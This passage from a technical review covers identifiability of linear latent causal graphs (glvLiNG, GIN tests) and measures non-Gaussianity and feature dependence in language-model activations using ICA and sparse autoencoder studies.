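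The main theorem uses sets that Dai and colleagues call *children bases*. A children base of a group is a set of the same size whose members can all be matched with the group in this way. For {L1, L2, L3}, one such set is {L1, X1, X3}. Two irreducible graphs are equivalent exactly when some relabeling of the variables gives them the same children bases for

- the set of all latent variables
- that set plus each observed variable in turn.

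Without latent variables, this reduces to a known result, under which only the direction of feedback loops is uncertain.

A second theorem shows that two kinds of moves connect all the graphs in an equivalence class, apart from the names of the latent variables. One reverses a feedback loop and redirects the arrows that enter it. The other adds or removes a single arrow. Whether an arrow V → W can be added depends on the largest number of latent variables other than V that can be matched with variables that are neither V nor its children. Adding the arrow leaves the set of possible distributions unchanged exactly when excluding W from the matching lowers that number. An arrow can be removed if this rule would allow adding it back.

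This explains the earlier ambiguity about L5 and L6, which shared all their children. In the graph without an arrow between them, L6 is the only variable that L5 does not affect directly. L6 is also the only other latent variable, and it can match only itself. Leaving L6 out reduces the number of matches from one to zero, so we cannot tell from the data whether L5 → L6 exists.

### What the data determine about the two-child example

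In the example graph with L1 above L2 and L3, the same rule gives a very different result:

| Source of a new arrow | Latent variables to match | Available targets | Matches | Matches without any one target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L2, L3 | X1, X2, X3, X4 | 2 | 2 |
| L2 | L1, L3 | L1, L3, X3, X4 | 2 | 2 |
| L3 | L1, L2 | L1, L2, X1, X2 | 2 | 2 |
| X1 | L1, L2, L3 | L1, L2, L3, X2, X3, X4 | 3 | 3 |

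X2, X3 and X4 behave like X1. Leaving out a target never reduces the number of matches, so every possible new arrow would change the set of distributions. None of the six existing arrows is removable, and the graph has no loops to reverse. The equivalence class therefore contains only this graph, apart from relabelings of the latent variables. In principle, the data determine that L1 exists, that it causes L2 and L3, and that neither of these causes the other.

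The mixing matrix shows why. With all coefficients equal to 1, three possible graphs have these latent columns:

| Graph above the measures | Latent columns |
|---|---|
| L1 → L2 and L1 → L3 | (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| L2 → L3, without L1 | (1, 1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| L1 → L2, L1 → L3 and L2 → L3 | (1, 1, 2, 2), (1, 1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1) |

In both graphs that include L1, the GIN direction test between L2 and L3 fails in both directions, so we cannot use it to tell whether L2 also affects L3. The two graphs can be distinguished by their mixing matrices.

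If L2 does affect L3, less of the graph is identifiable. L2's available targets are then L1, X3 and X4, and L1 can match only itself, so the rule allows adding L2 → L1. Adding it makes L2 → L3 removable. For instance, the equations L1 = L2/2 + E1, L2 = L1 + E2 and L3 = 2L1 + E3 give the same latent columns up to scale, although L2 has no direct effect on L3.

Ruling out feedback loops makes it possible to recover the arrow from L2 to L3, but not the size of the effect. The columns (1, 1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have four non-zero entries, and either could belong to L1. The direct effect of L2 on L3 is 1 or 2, depending on which column is assigned to L1.

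### The algorithm and its experiments

Dai and colleagues built an algorithm called glvLiNG on these results:

1. Overcomplete ICA estimates the mixing matrix.
2. The algorithm constructs a graph whose ranks match those of the estimated matrix. It finds the arrows out of latent variables first, then those out of each observed variable separately.
3. Repeated moves generate the rest of the equivalence class.

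glvLiNG recovers the whole class if the ICA estimates are perfect and no ranks are coincidentally low. Its second step took under five seconds for ten variables, while a general-purpose optimization method took hours for more than five variables.

The first step is the weak point in practice. The number of latent variables is identifiable in theory, but existing ICA programs require it as an input, so the researchers tried several values and chose the one that best fitted held-out data. Estimated ranks can also contradict one another, in which case the algorithm looks for a consistent set close to the estimates.

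Simulations compared glvLiNG with LaHiCaSl and PO-LiNGAM, two algorithms that use GIN tests, on graphs of 5 to 13 variables with uniform noise and 1,000 to 200,000 samples. The GIN-based methods did slightly better on sparse graphs, with an average of one parent per variable, but glvLiNG did considerably better on denser graphs, with an average of three. With 13 variables, increasing the number of latent variables from one to five raised glvLiNG's average number of wrong arrows from 33.1 to 35.7 and PO-LiNGAM's from 35.3 to 50.7.

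These error counts are high for both methods. Thirteen variables with an average of three parents have about 39 arrows, so a graph with no arrows would have about 39 errors at most. The dense simulations show that glvLiNG performs better on complicated graphs than its competitors, but they don't show that it recovers those graphs well.

Dai and colleagues also analyzed the Hong Kong stock returns that the Triad algorithm had grouped in 2019. They obtained a class of 19,008 graphs, each with two latent variables and 29 to 34 arrows. One latent variable affected Swire Pacific, Cheung Kong and Hutchison, the last two of which belonged to the same business group. HSBC and Hang Seng Bank formed a feedback loop and affected nine other variables. In a longer series of returns for 14 Hong Kong stocks, Chen, Peng and colleagues instead found an arrow from Hang Seng Bank to its majority owner, HSBC,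 but the true graph is unknown here too.

### The case against structural assumptions

Dai and colleagues argue that methods for latent variables rely too heavily on assumptions about the graph, such as pure children, no triangles or no effects of observed variables on latent ones. Researchers often cannot test these assumptions, which differ between methods, so it is hard to know which method suits a dataset. With an equivalence theorem, researchers can know what the data can determine before they design an algorithm.

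They supported this argument by giving LaHiCaSl and PO-LiNGAM perfect answers to every GIN test on random graphs that could violate their assumptions. Both methods usually returned too few arrows and got more than half of the arrows wrong. These errors came from the structural assumptions alone, so larger samples would not correct them.

Dropping the assumptions gives a less specific answer. Of all connected graphs with three observed and two latent variables, 480,640 are irreducible. These fall into 783 equivalence classes, an average of about 614 graphs per class if graphs that differ only in the names of their latent variables count separately. Most of these graphs contain feedback loops, so a researcher who can rule out feedback may narrow the class considerably. Dai and colleagues leave the use of such background knowledge to future work.

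Even in a large class, if one observed variable causes another, directly or indirectly, in one graph, it does so in every graph. This helps anyone planning an experiment on observed variables. It doesn't help with a latent hierarchy in which no observed variable causes another and all the uncertainty concerns the latent variables.

The approach also keeps the assumptions of linearity and of non-Gaussian, mutually independent noise terms. The result depends even more on these assumptions without structural ones, because the algorithm has to estimate every column of the mixing matrix. In the two-child example, it has to estimate seven columns from four observed variables. Dai and colleagues describe glvLiNG as a proof of concept and suggest replacing overcomplete ICA with methods that estimate ranks directly.

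## Measurements of non-Gaussianity in neural activations, 2023–2026

glvLiNG, LaHiCaSl and the other methods that use higher-order statistics all need non-Gaussian noise terms. Researchers can check how far a language model's activations are from Gaussian by measuring them, but the results depend heavily on what they measure. Probability theory also gives two expectations that seem to conflict.

### Cramér's theorem and the central limit theorem

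Xie and colleagues supported the non-Gaussian assumption by citing Cramér's theorem, under which a sum of independent parts is never exactly Gaussian if any part is non-Gaussian. *Three remarkable properties of the Normal distribution* (2018) credits the statement to Lévy in 1935 and the proof to Cramér in 1936. By the central limit theorem, though, a sum of many independent parts is nearly Gaussian if none of them dominates.

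A sum of independent parts can be close to Gaussian without being exactly Gaussian. If part i contributes a share vᵢ of the variance and has excess kurtosis κᵢ, the sum has excess kurtosis Σvᵢ²κᵢ. For m parts with equal variance and the same nonzero excess kurtosis κ, this is κ/m, which approaches zero as m grows but never reaches it.

The parts of a sum can also be much further from Gaussian than the sum itself. *Stability of Bernstein's Theorem and Soft Doubling for Vector Gaussian Channels* (2022) describes a bound that Sapogov proved. If the sum's cumulative distribution is within ε of a Gaussian's, each part's is within a constant multiple of 1/√ln(1/ε) of a Gaussian's. No better rate is possible in general. Reducing ε from 0.001 to 0.000001 tightens this bound by only about 29%. Bobkov (2015), in *Stability of Cramer's Characterization of Normal Laws in Information Distances*, notes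 that no such bound holds for stricter measures of distance, such as total variation.

These theorems matter for the residual stream because one vector carries many features at once. A model can represent more features than the vector has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles, which researchers call superposition. The value along one feature's direction is then the feature's own activation plus *interference*, the small contributions of other features.

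In the simplest model, a feature equals 1 on a share p of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its excess kurtosis depends only on p:

| Share of tokens on which the feature is active | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 995 |
| 1% | 95 |
| 10% | 5.1 |
| 21% | about 0 |
| 50% | −2 |

The sum of 1,000 independent features with equal weights, each active on 0.1% of tokens, has an excess kurtosis of 995/1,000, or about 1. With 100,000 features, it is about 0.01. On average, one feature is active per token in the first case and 100 in the second, so the number of features active at once determines how close the sum is to Gaussian. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) makes a similar argument, using a version of the central limit theorem to show that interference approaches a Gaussian as the number of active features grows.

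Along a feature's own direction, the excess kurtosis depends on how much of the variance the feature accounts for. Suppose the feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, which gives it an excess kurtosis of about 995 on its own, and the interference is Gaussian. If the feature accounts for 10% of the variance, the excess kurtosis along the direction is 0.1² × 995, or about 10. If it accounts for 1%, the excess kurtosis is only 0.1. We should expect most directions in the residual stream to look nearly Gaussian and a minority, where one sparse feature is strong, to have heavy tails.

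### From random weights to outlier coordinates

In a wide, untrained network, each hidden unit adds up many randomly weighted inputs, so its value is close to Gaussian. *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights* (2026) proves a result of this kind for convolutional networks, even if the weights are not Gaussian, by applying the central limit theorem layer by layer. However, the randomness here comes from drawing the weights, so the theorem does not describe how a trained network's activations vary across inputs.

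Training can produce strongly non-Gaussian activations. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) tracked three convolutional networks as they learned to classify images. The excess kurtosis of the first layer's responses was close to zero early on, then rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. They examined the filters of one network and found that edge detectors formed at the same time.

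In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) measured kurtosis in a language model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. The researchers treated the coordinates of each token's vector as a sample, calculated its kurtosis and averaged over tokens. The average was far above 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian, but fell to almost exactly 3 after they applied a random rotation to the vectors.

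They concluded that training had given the individual coordinates a special role, which theory did not predict. They mainly suspected Adam, a training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this explanation with a 12-million-parameter model, in which the effect disappeared when simple gradient descent replaced Adam. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) removed outlier activations by changing both the optimizer and the attention function.

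A kurtosis of 3 after rotation does not mean that the features are Gaussian, because the coordinates of any fixed vector look like Gaussian samples after a random rotation. The kurtosis would also be 3 if every token activated exactly one feature. A GIN test depends on how the value along a given direction varies *across tokens*, which Elhage and colleagues did not measure.

### Measurements from quantization research

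Quantization means storing a network's numbers with fewer bits. Extreme values make this harder, so quantization researchers often measure kurtosis. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, studied residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In a simplified model with independent coordinates, they proved that mixing d coordinates with a dense orthogonal matrix divides excess kurtosis by roughly d. A residual connection prevents this reduction because it passes each coordinate on directly.

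They then trained language models with and without residual connections. In the 16th layer, the activations of the model without residual connections had an excess kurtosis of 0.259. The models with residual connections had sharply peaked activation distributions with extreme outliers. These models averaged 44.9% or 45.2% accuracy on eight benchmarks, depending on the optimizer, compared with 43.5% for the model without residual connections. At least at this size, models can therefore perform reasonably well without heavy-tailed coordinates.

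Activations with near-Gaussian coordinates could still contain non-Gaussian features. The proof mixes heavy-tailed components with an orthogonal matrix, which is reversible, so the components remain intact along other directions. *KurTail* (2025) also relies on this reversibility, choosing a rotation that lowers the kurtosis of activations in Llama 3.1 8B to make them easier to quantize.

Heavy tails can also be misleading if a histogram pools all the coordinates in a layer. Suppose 99% of coordinates are Gaussian with variance 1, and 1% are Gaussian with variance 100. The pooled values have an average square of 1.99 and an average fourth power of about 303, so their excess kurtosis is about 74, although every coordinate is Gaussian.

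Other measurements vary by model and by location within a model. *Expected Attention* (2025) found that the activations entering a transformer's feedforward layers were roughly Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. It also cites earlier work in which activations inside the attention and feedforward layers looked more Laplacian. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The model learned as well as a more conventional design, but some of its activations had lower kurtosis, in some cases by orders of magnitude. According to *WaterSIC* (2026), the outlier features of early language models have largely disappeared with modern training methods. The kurtosis of coordinates thus depends on the architecture and optimizer, and these choices may have little to do with the features a model represents.

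### Heavy tails and interpretable directions

Another group of studies examined directions that might correspond to features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) compared the kurtosis of SAE features with an automated interpretability score. To calculate the score, GPT-4 described a feature from text that activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activation on other text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

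Features with higher kurtosis tended to have higher scores, but the relationship was weak. The correlation is 0.24 in the paper's text but 0.15 in its table. Even at 0.24, kurtosis would account for only about 6% of the variation in scores. The researchers explained the relationship by arguing that interference is roughly Gaussian, so real features stand out by their heavy tails. Of the alternatives to SAEs they tried, ICA produced the most interpretable directions.

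*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) applied independent component analysis (ICA) to word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. The ICA directions were far more non-Gaussian than those from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds directions of high variance. Many of the ICA directions had an obvious meaning. For example, "ferrari" had high values on one direction for cars and another for Italian things.

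The researchers also ran ICA separately on embeddings for seven languages, with 50,000 words per language. When they matched the directions across languages, words with the same meaning tended to have high values on corresponding directions. PCA directions matched less well. Random patterns in one sample would not recur in embeddings from separate texts, so this is good evidence that at least some of the non-Gaussian directions reflect real structure. But a word embedding is the same wherever the word appears, whereas activations in a language model depend on context.

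### Fitting ICA to language models

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) is a much larger study of activations in three small language models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Liu and Han collected residual stream activations at one million randomly chosen tokens for each layer of each model. They then ran FastICA, a widely used ICA algorithm, which first *whitens* the data, removing correlations and giving every direction the same variance, and then searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible.

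FastICA often failed to converge. It normally stops when no component changes by more than a small threshold from one step to the next, so a few unstable components can cause a whole layer to fail. Liu and Han made three changes:

- They divided each activation vector by its length before fitting, which reduced the influence of tokens with unusually large activations.
- If the usual criterion failed, they accepted a layer when 95% of its components had stabilized, and marked the rest as unstable.
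- If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers converged before the third change:

| Tokens | Usual criterion, original vectors | Usual criterion, normalized | 95% criterion, original vectors | 95% criterion, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
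| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million tokens, the first two changes raised the number of usable layers from two to ten. But ICA can converge without finding real structure. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) explains that even Gaussian data have some clearly non-Gaussian projections if the number of samples is similar to the number of dimensions. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so the convergence of nine layers with 1,000 tokens could partly reflect such chance projections. A million tokens provide about 1,300 per dimension, which makes this problem much less serious.

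### Random, SAE and ICA directions

In each layer, Liu and Han compared the excess kurtosis of the normalized activations along 32,768 random directions, the directions of publicly available SAEs, and the ICA directions.

In all three models, random directions were close to Gaussian, SAE directions were more non-Gaussian, and ICA directions were the most non-Gaussian. This agrees with the two theorems, from which we would expect most directions to be mixtures of many features and a few to be dominated by one.

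However, ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so the fact that it ranks first mainly confirms that the algorithm worked. The gap between SAE and random directions is more informative because SAEs do not maximize kurtosis. But a gap of this kind is still expected, because SAE training rewards features that are inactive on most tokens, and such features have high kurtosis, as in the simple model above.

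Normalization also affects the comparison, because dividing each vector by its length can remove heavy tails. Suppose the activations were Gaussian except that 1% of tokens had vectors ten times as long as the others. By the same arithmetic as for the pooled coordinates, every direction would then have an excess kurtosis of about 74 before normalization. The result for random directions therefore shows only that *normalized* activations are close to Gaussian, and a causal analysis of the original activations could start from a very different distribution.

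Normalization is also a problem for the linear model behind GIN. Dividing a vector by its length is a nonlinear operation, and because the length depends on all the features, it rescales each feature by an amount that depends on the others. This could create dependence between noise terms that were independent.

### Narrow patterns and broad concepts

Liu and Han next measured how much context each ICA component needs. They took the texts that activated a component most strongly and cut them down to the last token, the last two tokens and so on. For each text, they recorded the length of the shortest ending for which the component kept its sign and remained among the 15 strongest. They counted any text that needed more than 11 tokens as 11, then averaged the lengths for each component.

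Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context. The rank correlation between the two was between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Four examples show the pattern:

| Liu and Han's label | Average context needed, in tokens | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| The word "after" | 1.0 | 298 |
| Scientific research or citation | 2.0 | 33 |
| Gaming language | 3.2 | 31 |
| Repetition of an earlier section header | 7.7 | 23 |

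Liu and Han suggest that this explains why features with high kurtosis had higher interpretability scores in the earlier SAE work. A few examples are enough to show that a component responds to a single word, but they may not show what activates a component that responds to broader context. High scores may therefore partly reflect how easy a feature is to describe.

This is a problem for recovering a latent hierarchy, because variables near the top are likely to be broad. A feature for French could be active on a large share of tokens in a multilingual collection, while a feature for French legal prose would be rare. In the simple model, a feature active on 21% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of zero, so a method that selects directions by kurtosis would miss it. Liu and Han ran FastICA with a measure of non-Gaussianity that is less sensitive to extreme values than kurtosis, but it still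 found mostly local patterns in the early layers.

A direction test is more likely to work between a broad feature and a narrow one than between two broad features near the top of a hierarchy. In the earlier example with L1 → L2, GIN could rule out the wrong direction if either L1 or L2's own noise term was non-Gaussian. Heavy tails in the narrow feature's noise could therefore be enough, even if the broad feature is nearly Gaussian.

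ICA finds some broader components. In GPT-2 Small, one component responded to "bank" in a sentence about withdrawing money and also to "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". It stayed close to zero throughout a sentence about studying in a library. Components that depended on more context became more common in later layers, but those that depended on the most context were often most common in the middle layers.

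### The audit of 150 components

To find out whether people can interpret the components, Liu and Han randomly selected 50 from each model. An annotator examined the texts that activated each component, proposed a label, and tested it on new sentences that should or should not activate the component.

| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
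| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

A second expert then tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new sentences and judged that the evidence supported 121 of them and partly supported the other six.

These results are impressive, but the second expert was not blind, having seen the original labels before designing the tests. The sample included only components that had converged, and annotators labeled only the sign with the strongest response. The audit had no comparison group of random or SAE directions, so it cannot measure how much ICA improved interpretability. The labels lean toward narrow patterns, with 54 for words, 33 for phrases and 11 for features such as capitalization, compared with 20 for sentence-level patterns and 25 for position, long-range or more general patterns.

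In another experiment, Liu and Han trained a classifier to recognize concepts, such as the topic of a news article, using only the values of a few selected components. ICA components performed about as well as public SAE features and better than PCA components. Non-Gaussian directions thus seem to contain more usable information about concepts than high-variance directions. This is evidence that non-Gaussian directions are useful features, but it does not show that they are variables in a causal graph.

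ICA and SAEs also yield different features. Liu and Han matched each ICA component to its closest SAE direction and found that the typical match was only moderate. In GPT-2 Small, three components chosen to show the range had cosine similarities of 0.10, 0.44 and 0.75 with their nearest SAE directions, where 1 means an identical direction. A researcher could therefore get different variables, with different kurtosis, from the same layer depending on the method.

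### How many samples ICA needs

Ricci and colleagues studied how much data FastICA needs to find a non-Gaussian direction in d dimensions. In their main model, the data are Gaussian in every direction except one, where a variable equal to 1 or −1 is mixed with Gaussian noise. After whitening, no method based on covariances can detect that direction.

FastICA's search is hard because it begins with a random direction, whose cosine similarity with the hidden direction is typically about 1/√d. The first informative term in the quantity that FastICA optimizes depends on the fourth power of this similarity, which is about 1/d². The random error in an average over n samples is about 1/√n. By this rough calculation, the term is larger than the error only if n is greater than about d⁴, the rate that Ricci and colleagues proved.

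Other methods need less data. The last column of the table shows each rate for GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. These figures leave out constant factors, so they are only rough guides.

| Method | Samples needed, roughly | With 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search with unlimited computing power | d | 768 |
| Best efficient algorithms | d² | 590,000 |
| Ordinary stochastic gradient descent | d³ | 453 million |
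| FastICA | d⁴ | 348 billion |

Liu and Han used a million tokens, which is about 1.7 times d² for GPT-2 Small but only about a fifth of d² for Gemma 2 2B (d = 2,304 dimensions). According to this theory, FastICA should have found almost nothing in either model.

FastICA can need fewer samples on real data than on data from the theoretical model. When Ricci and colleagues applied it to small patches of photographs, it made no progress with 2d samples but immediate progress with 2d², far fewer than d⁴. They think the strong non-Gaussianity of images makes up for the algorithm's inefficiency. The recurring, interpretable components in ICA Lens suggest that the same is true of language model activations.

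Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, ran FastICA on text embeddings from 25 models, using datasets of 80 to 5,000 pairs of texts. When they used many components, the algorithm failed to converge or gave no clear signal. It worked best with 32 or 64 components, which they attributed to the small size and uniformity of their datasets.

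If ICA's search depends on strong non-Gaussianity, it is most likely to miss directions that are only slightly non-Gaussian, so the kurtosis of the components it finds is a poor guide to that of a typical feature. This directly affects glvLiNG, which relies on ICA to estimate the mixing matrix. A GIN test does not have to search all d dimensions if the researcher already has feature directions, for example from an SAE. The number of samples it needs then depends on the noise in those features. None of these studies measured that noise separately from what the features inherit from their causes.

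## Whether activations meet the independence assumption

The measurements by Liu and Han support the claim that some directions in activations are non-Gaussian. The guarantees behind GIN depend on two other claims, that the noise terms of the hidden features are non-Gaussian and that they are independent of one another and of the features' parents.

Neither of these follows from the first claim. Suppose L2 = L1 + ε2, where L1 has an excess kurtosis of 995, like a feature active on 0.1% of tokens, and ε2 is Gaussian with the same variance. L2 then has an excess kurtosis of about 249, even though its noise is Gaussian. Noise terms can also be strongly non-Gaussian and still depend on one another, for instance if a common cause determines how large they all are. We can't detect this dependence from kurtosis, which describes one variable at a time.

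### Reasons for optimism

If a feature is active on 1% of tokens and its parents do not fully determine on which tokens it is active, its noise term will usually be far from Gaussian. Language models also seem to combine features by adding vectors. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier evidence that the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

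Data are plentiful too. Muchane and colleagues trained on 1 billion residual stream vectors from Gemma 2 2B, 2,500 times the 400,000 samples needed, by the earlier rough calculation, for noise with an excess kurtosis of only 0.1.

However, vector addition describes how a layer stores features. GIN also requires linear equations between the features' activations, which vector addition does not imply. For example, the corgi vector can be a sum that includes the dog vector even if the corgi feature is active only when the dog feature is.

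### A general feature that switches specific ones on

Suppose a general feature P, such as French text, equals 1 on 10% of tokens and 0 on the rest. When P is 1, each of three specific features, S1, S2 and S3, equals 1 with probability 0.5, independently of the other two. When P is 0, all three are 0.

Each specific feature has a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.0475. Any two of them have a covariance of 0.1 × 0.25 − 0.05² = 0.0225. If we add a fourth such feature, S4, every entry in the covariance block between {S1, S2} and {S3, S4} is 0.0225, so the block has rank 1, as it should for features that share one parent.

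The equal covariances also make S1 − S2 uncorrelated with S3. But the two are dependent:

| S3 | Share of all tokens | Chance that P is 1 | Variance of S1 − S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 0.5 |
| 0 | 95% | 5.3% | 0.026 |

If S3 is active, P must be active too, so S1 and S2 can differ. If S3 is inactive, P is probably inactive too, in which case S1 and S2 are both 0. GIN therefore fails even though the hierarchy is real.

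The linear equation for S1 is S1 = P/2 + n1, where the noise term n1 is 0 when P is 0, and 1/2 or −1/2 with equal probability when P is 1. This noise is non-Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of 7, more than twice that of a Laplace variable. It is uncorrelated with P and with the other noise terms, but it is not independent of them. Since n1² = P/4, P determines the size of n1, and n1, n2 and n3 are always zero or non-zero together.

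The specific features are independent given P, so they still meet the definition of pure children. The linear model also requires that P not change the spread of each child around its average, though P can shift the average itself.

Adding more variables to Y does not help, however large the family is. Any weighted combination of P and its specific features is 0 when P is 0. Unless all the weights are 0, the combination is sometimes non-zero when P is 1, so it is more likely to be non-zero when S3 is active.

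The direction test fails as well. If a researcher can observe both P and S1, regressing S1 on P leaves the residual S1 − P/2, which depends on P, as above. Regressing P on S1 leaves P − 0.947S1, which depends on S1 because it is always 0.053 when S1 is 1 but can be 0 or 1 when S1 is 0. An algorithm that treats these two failures as evidence of a latent common cause would add a variable that does not exist.

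Even a small sample would usually be enough to detect this dependence. In 1,000 tokens, S1 − S2 would be non-zero on about 25 of the 50 tokens where S3 is active and on about 25 of the other 950.

Interference can hide this dependence, however. Suppose the researcher reads each feature along its direction in the residual stream, with independent Gaussian noise on each reading. If the feature accounts for 10% of the variance of its reading, detecting the dependence takes about 16,000 tokens under the earlier three-standard-error rule. At 1%, it takes about 180 million. GIN would then appear to hold in most studies, but only because the test was too weak to detect the dependence.

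### How far learned features follow this pattern

Several recent SAEs have the gate built in. In Muchane and colleagues' SAE, each general feature has its own small autoencoder, which runs only when the general feature is active and keeps only the strongest specific feature. For example, one general feature responds to marriage in several languages, and its specific features include divorce and engagement. This design reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE at every size tested, so the gate seems to suit the data. But the design also adds many specific features, which could explain part of the improvement.

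*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) also allows a child feature to be active only when its parent is. It examines *activation coverage*, the usual measure for finding such pairs in SAEs. Coverage is the share of the child's active tokens on which the parent is also active. In the example above, P covers 100% of S1's active tokens, while S1 covers 50% of P's.

High coverage was poor evidence of a shared concept. One feature with no clear meaning was active on 20% of tokens and had perfect coverage of most of the sparse, interpretable features. Another responded to words for time, such as "today", but weak activations made it look like the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat". Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to align with the child's concept.

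These false pairs are still a problem for GIN. If one feature can vary only when a second is active, the first feature's noise depends on the second, even if their meanings are unrelated.

Standard SAEs can also show the reverse of the gated pattern through *feature absorption*, in which a specific latent (an SAE's estimate of a feature) suppresses the general one. If the latent for P turns off whenever S1 is active, the covariance between the two latents is −0.0025, while the covariance between the actual features is 0.045. A causal analysis of the latents would start from a covariance with the wrong sign.

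Such errors are especially likely in a hierarchy, because parents and children occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows that an SAE with limited capacity can lower its error by merging features that often co-occur. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) finds that its training method recovers every feature only if co-occurrence stays below a threshold.

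Gated pairs thus appear often enough for researchers to design SAEs around them, but none of this work estimates what share of a language model's features are gated. SAEs with built-in gates cannot provide this estimate, because their design forces their latents to follow the pattern.

### Measured dependence between features

The most direct measurements come from word embeddings. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, ran ICA on 300-dimensional embeddings and calculated E[Si²Sj²] for pairs of components. The components have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so this average is 1 for an independent pair. It is higher if the two components tend to take large values on the same words.

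The most dependent pairs scored about 2 on average. A component for cooked dishes and one for beer scored 1.93, and a component for blood and organs and one for medical disorders scored 2.12. The dishes component scored 0.99 with one for statesmen and philosophers. By the same measure, n1 and n2 in the gated example score 10.

The dependence reflects meaning. "Ribose", for example, had high values on both a component for DNA and one for acids. When Oyama and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini which of two components was more closely related to a third, it chose the one most dependent on the third 69% of the time and a weakly dependent one 27% of the time. This dependence remained even though ICA looks for independent directions. But these were the extreme pairs, and the samples were single words, so the figures are weak evidence about the average pair of features in a language model.

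*MetaSAEs* (2026) measures how often pairs of SAE latents activate together by correlating their on-or-off states. In the gated example, this correlation is 0.47 for any two specific features. A researcher has to examine at least three features at once to determine whether GIN holds, because the pairwise correlations can be the same whether it holds or not. Three features could have the same activation rates and correlations as those in the gated example and still make S1 − S2 independent of S3, if all three were active together on 2.375% of tokens. In the gated example, they are active together on 1.25%.

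### Attempts at causal discovery on activations

No published study appears to run GIN or covariance-rank tests on a language model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of interpretability, has sections on ICA and on whether SAE features are identifiable, but none on this kind of causal discovery.

In the closest work, *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, Chen, Liu and Wang (2025) used GPT-4 and DeepSeek to write stories in three styles. Each story has a background, a condition and an ending. They fed the stories to six language models and recorded the last hidden states. Their method assumes that three latent variables, one for each part of a story, follow a linear model with independent noise terms, at most one of them Gaussian. In this model, the causal arrows between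 the variables are the same in every style, but their coefficients differ.

The method works like DirectLiNGAM, but it chooses among ICA directions instead of among observed variables. At each step, it uses HSIC to select the direction most independent of its residuals across all styles.

Chen and colleagues expected arrows from background to condition, from condition to ending, and from background to ending. Their method found 15 of these 18 arrows across the six models, while an earlier method found 8. A program that put the variables in a random order and drew all three arrows to match would find 9 on average, so 15 is a promising result. But the expected graph contains every possible arrow, so the experiment cannot show whether the method would leave out an arrow that doesn't belong. The causal model also requires three variables to account for all the variation in the hidden states.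 The researchers did not test whether the noise terms were independent, and they describe the study as a proof of concept.

*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) fits a much larger linear model to Pythia-160m activations from 50 million tokens. Each feature can depend on other features at the same token and on features at up to 20 earlier tokens. Some of the same-token links resemble links from a general feature to a more specific one. For example, a feature for months affects one for full dates, with a coefficient of 0.02, and a feature for part of a legal citation affects one for a fuller citation, with a coefficient of 0.23.

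Training penalizes the absolute size of the noise terms, which corresponds to modeling them as independent Laplace variables. This encourages the model to find such noise but does not test whether the noise is independent. Song and colleagues compared their method with regression on SAE latents, using texts with known patterns, such as legal documents in which "appeals" precedes "affirmed". They scored each method by dividing its strongest coefficient by the standard deviation of all its coefficients. On legal text, their method scored 19.95 and regression scored 0.54. However, their method also penalizes non-zero coefficients, which lowers the standard deviation and raises the score.

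A method that learns the features and the graph together may also learn noise terms instead of the causal variables. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example in which s1 causes s2 and an encoder learns s1 and the residual of s2. These two quantities are independent, so a method that only looks for independent residuals accepts a graph with no arrows. ICA can fail in the same way on a linear hierarchy, because the most independent directions may be the noise terms. Chen and colleagues use differences between writing styles to avoid this, and Song and colleagues use variation over time. A GIN test avoids the problem only if the researcher chooses the observed variables by some other criterion.

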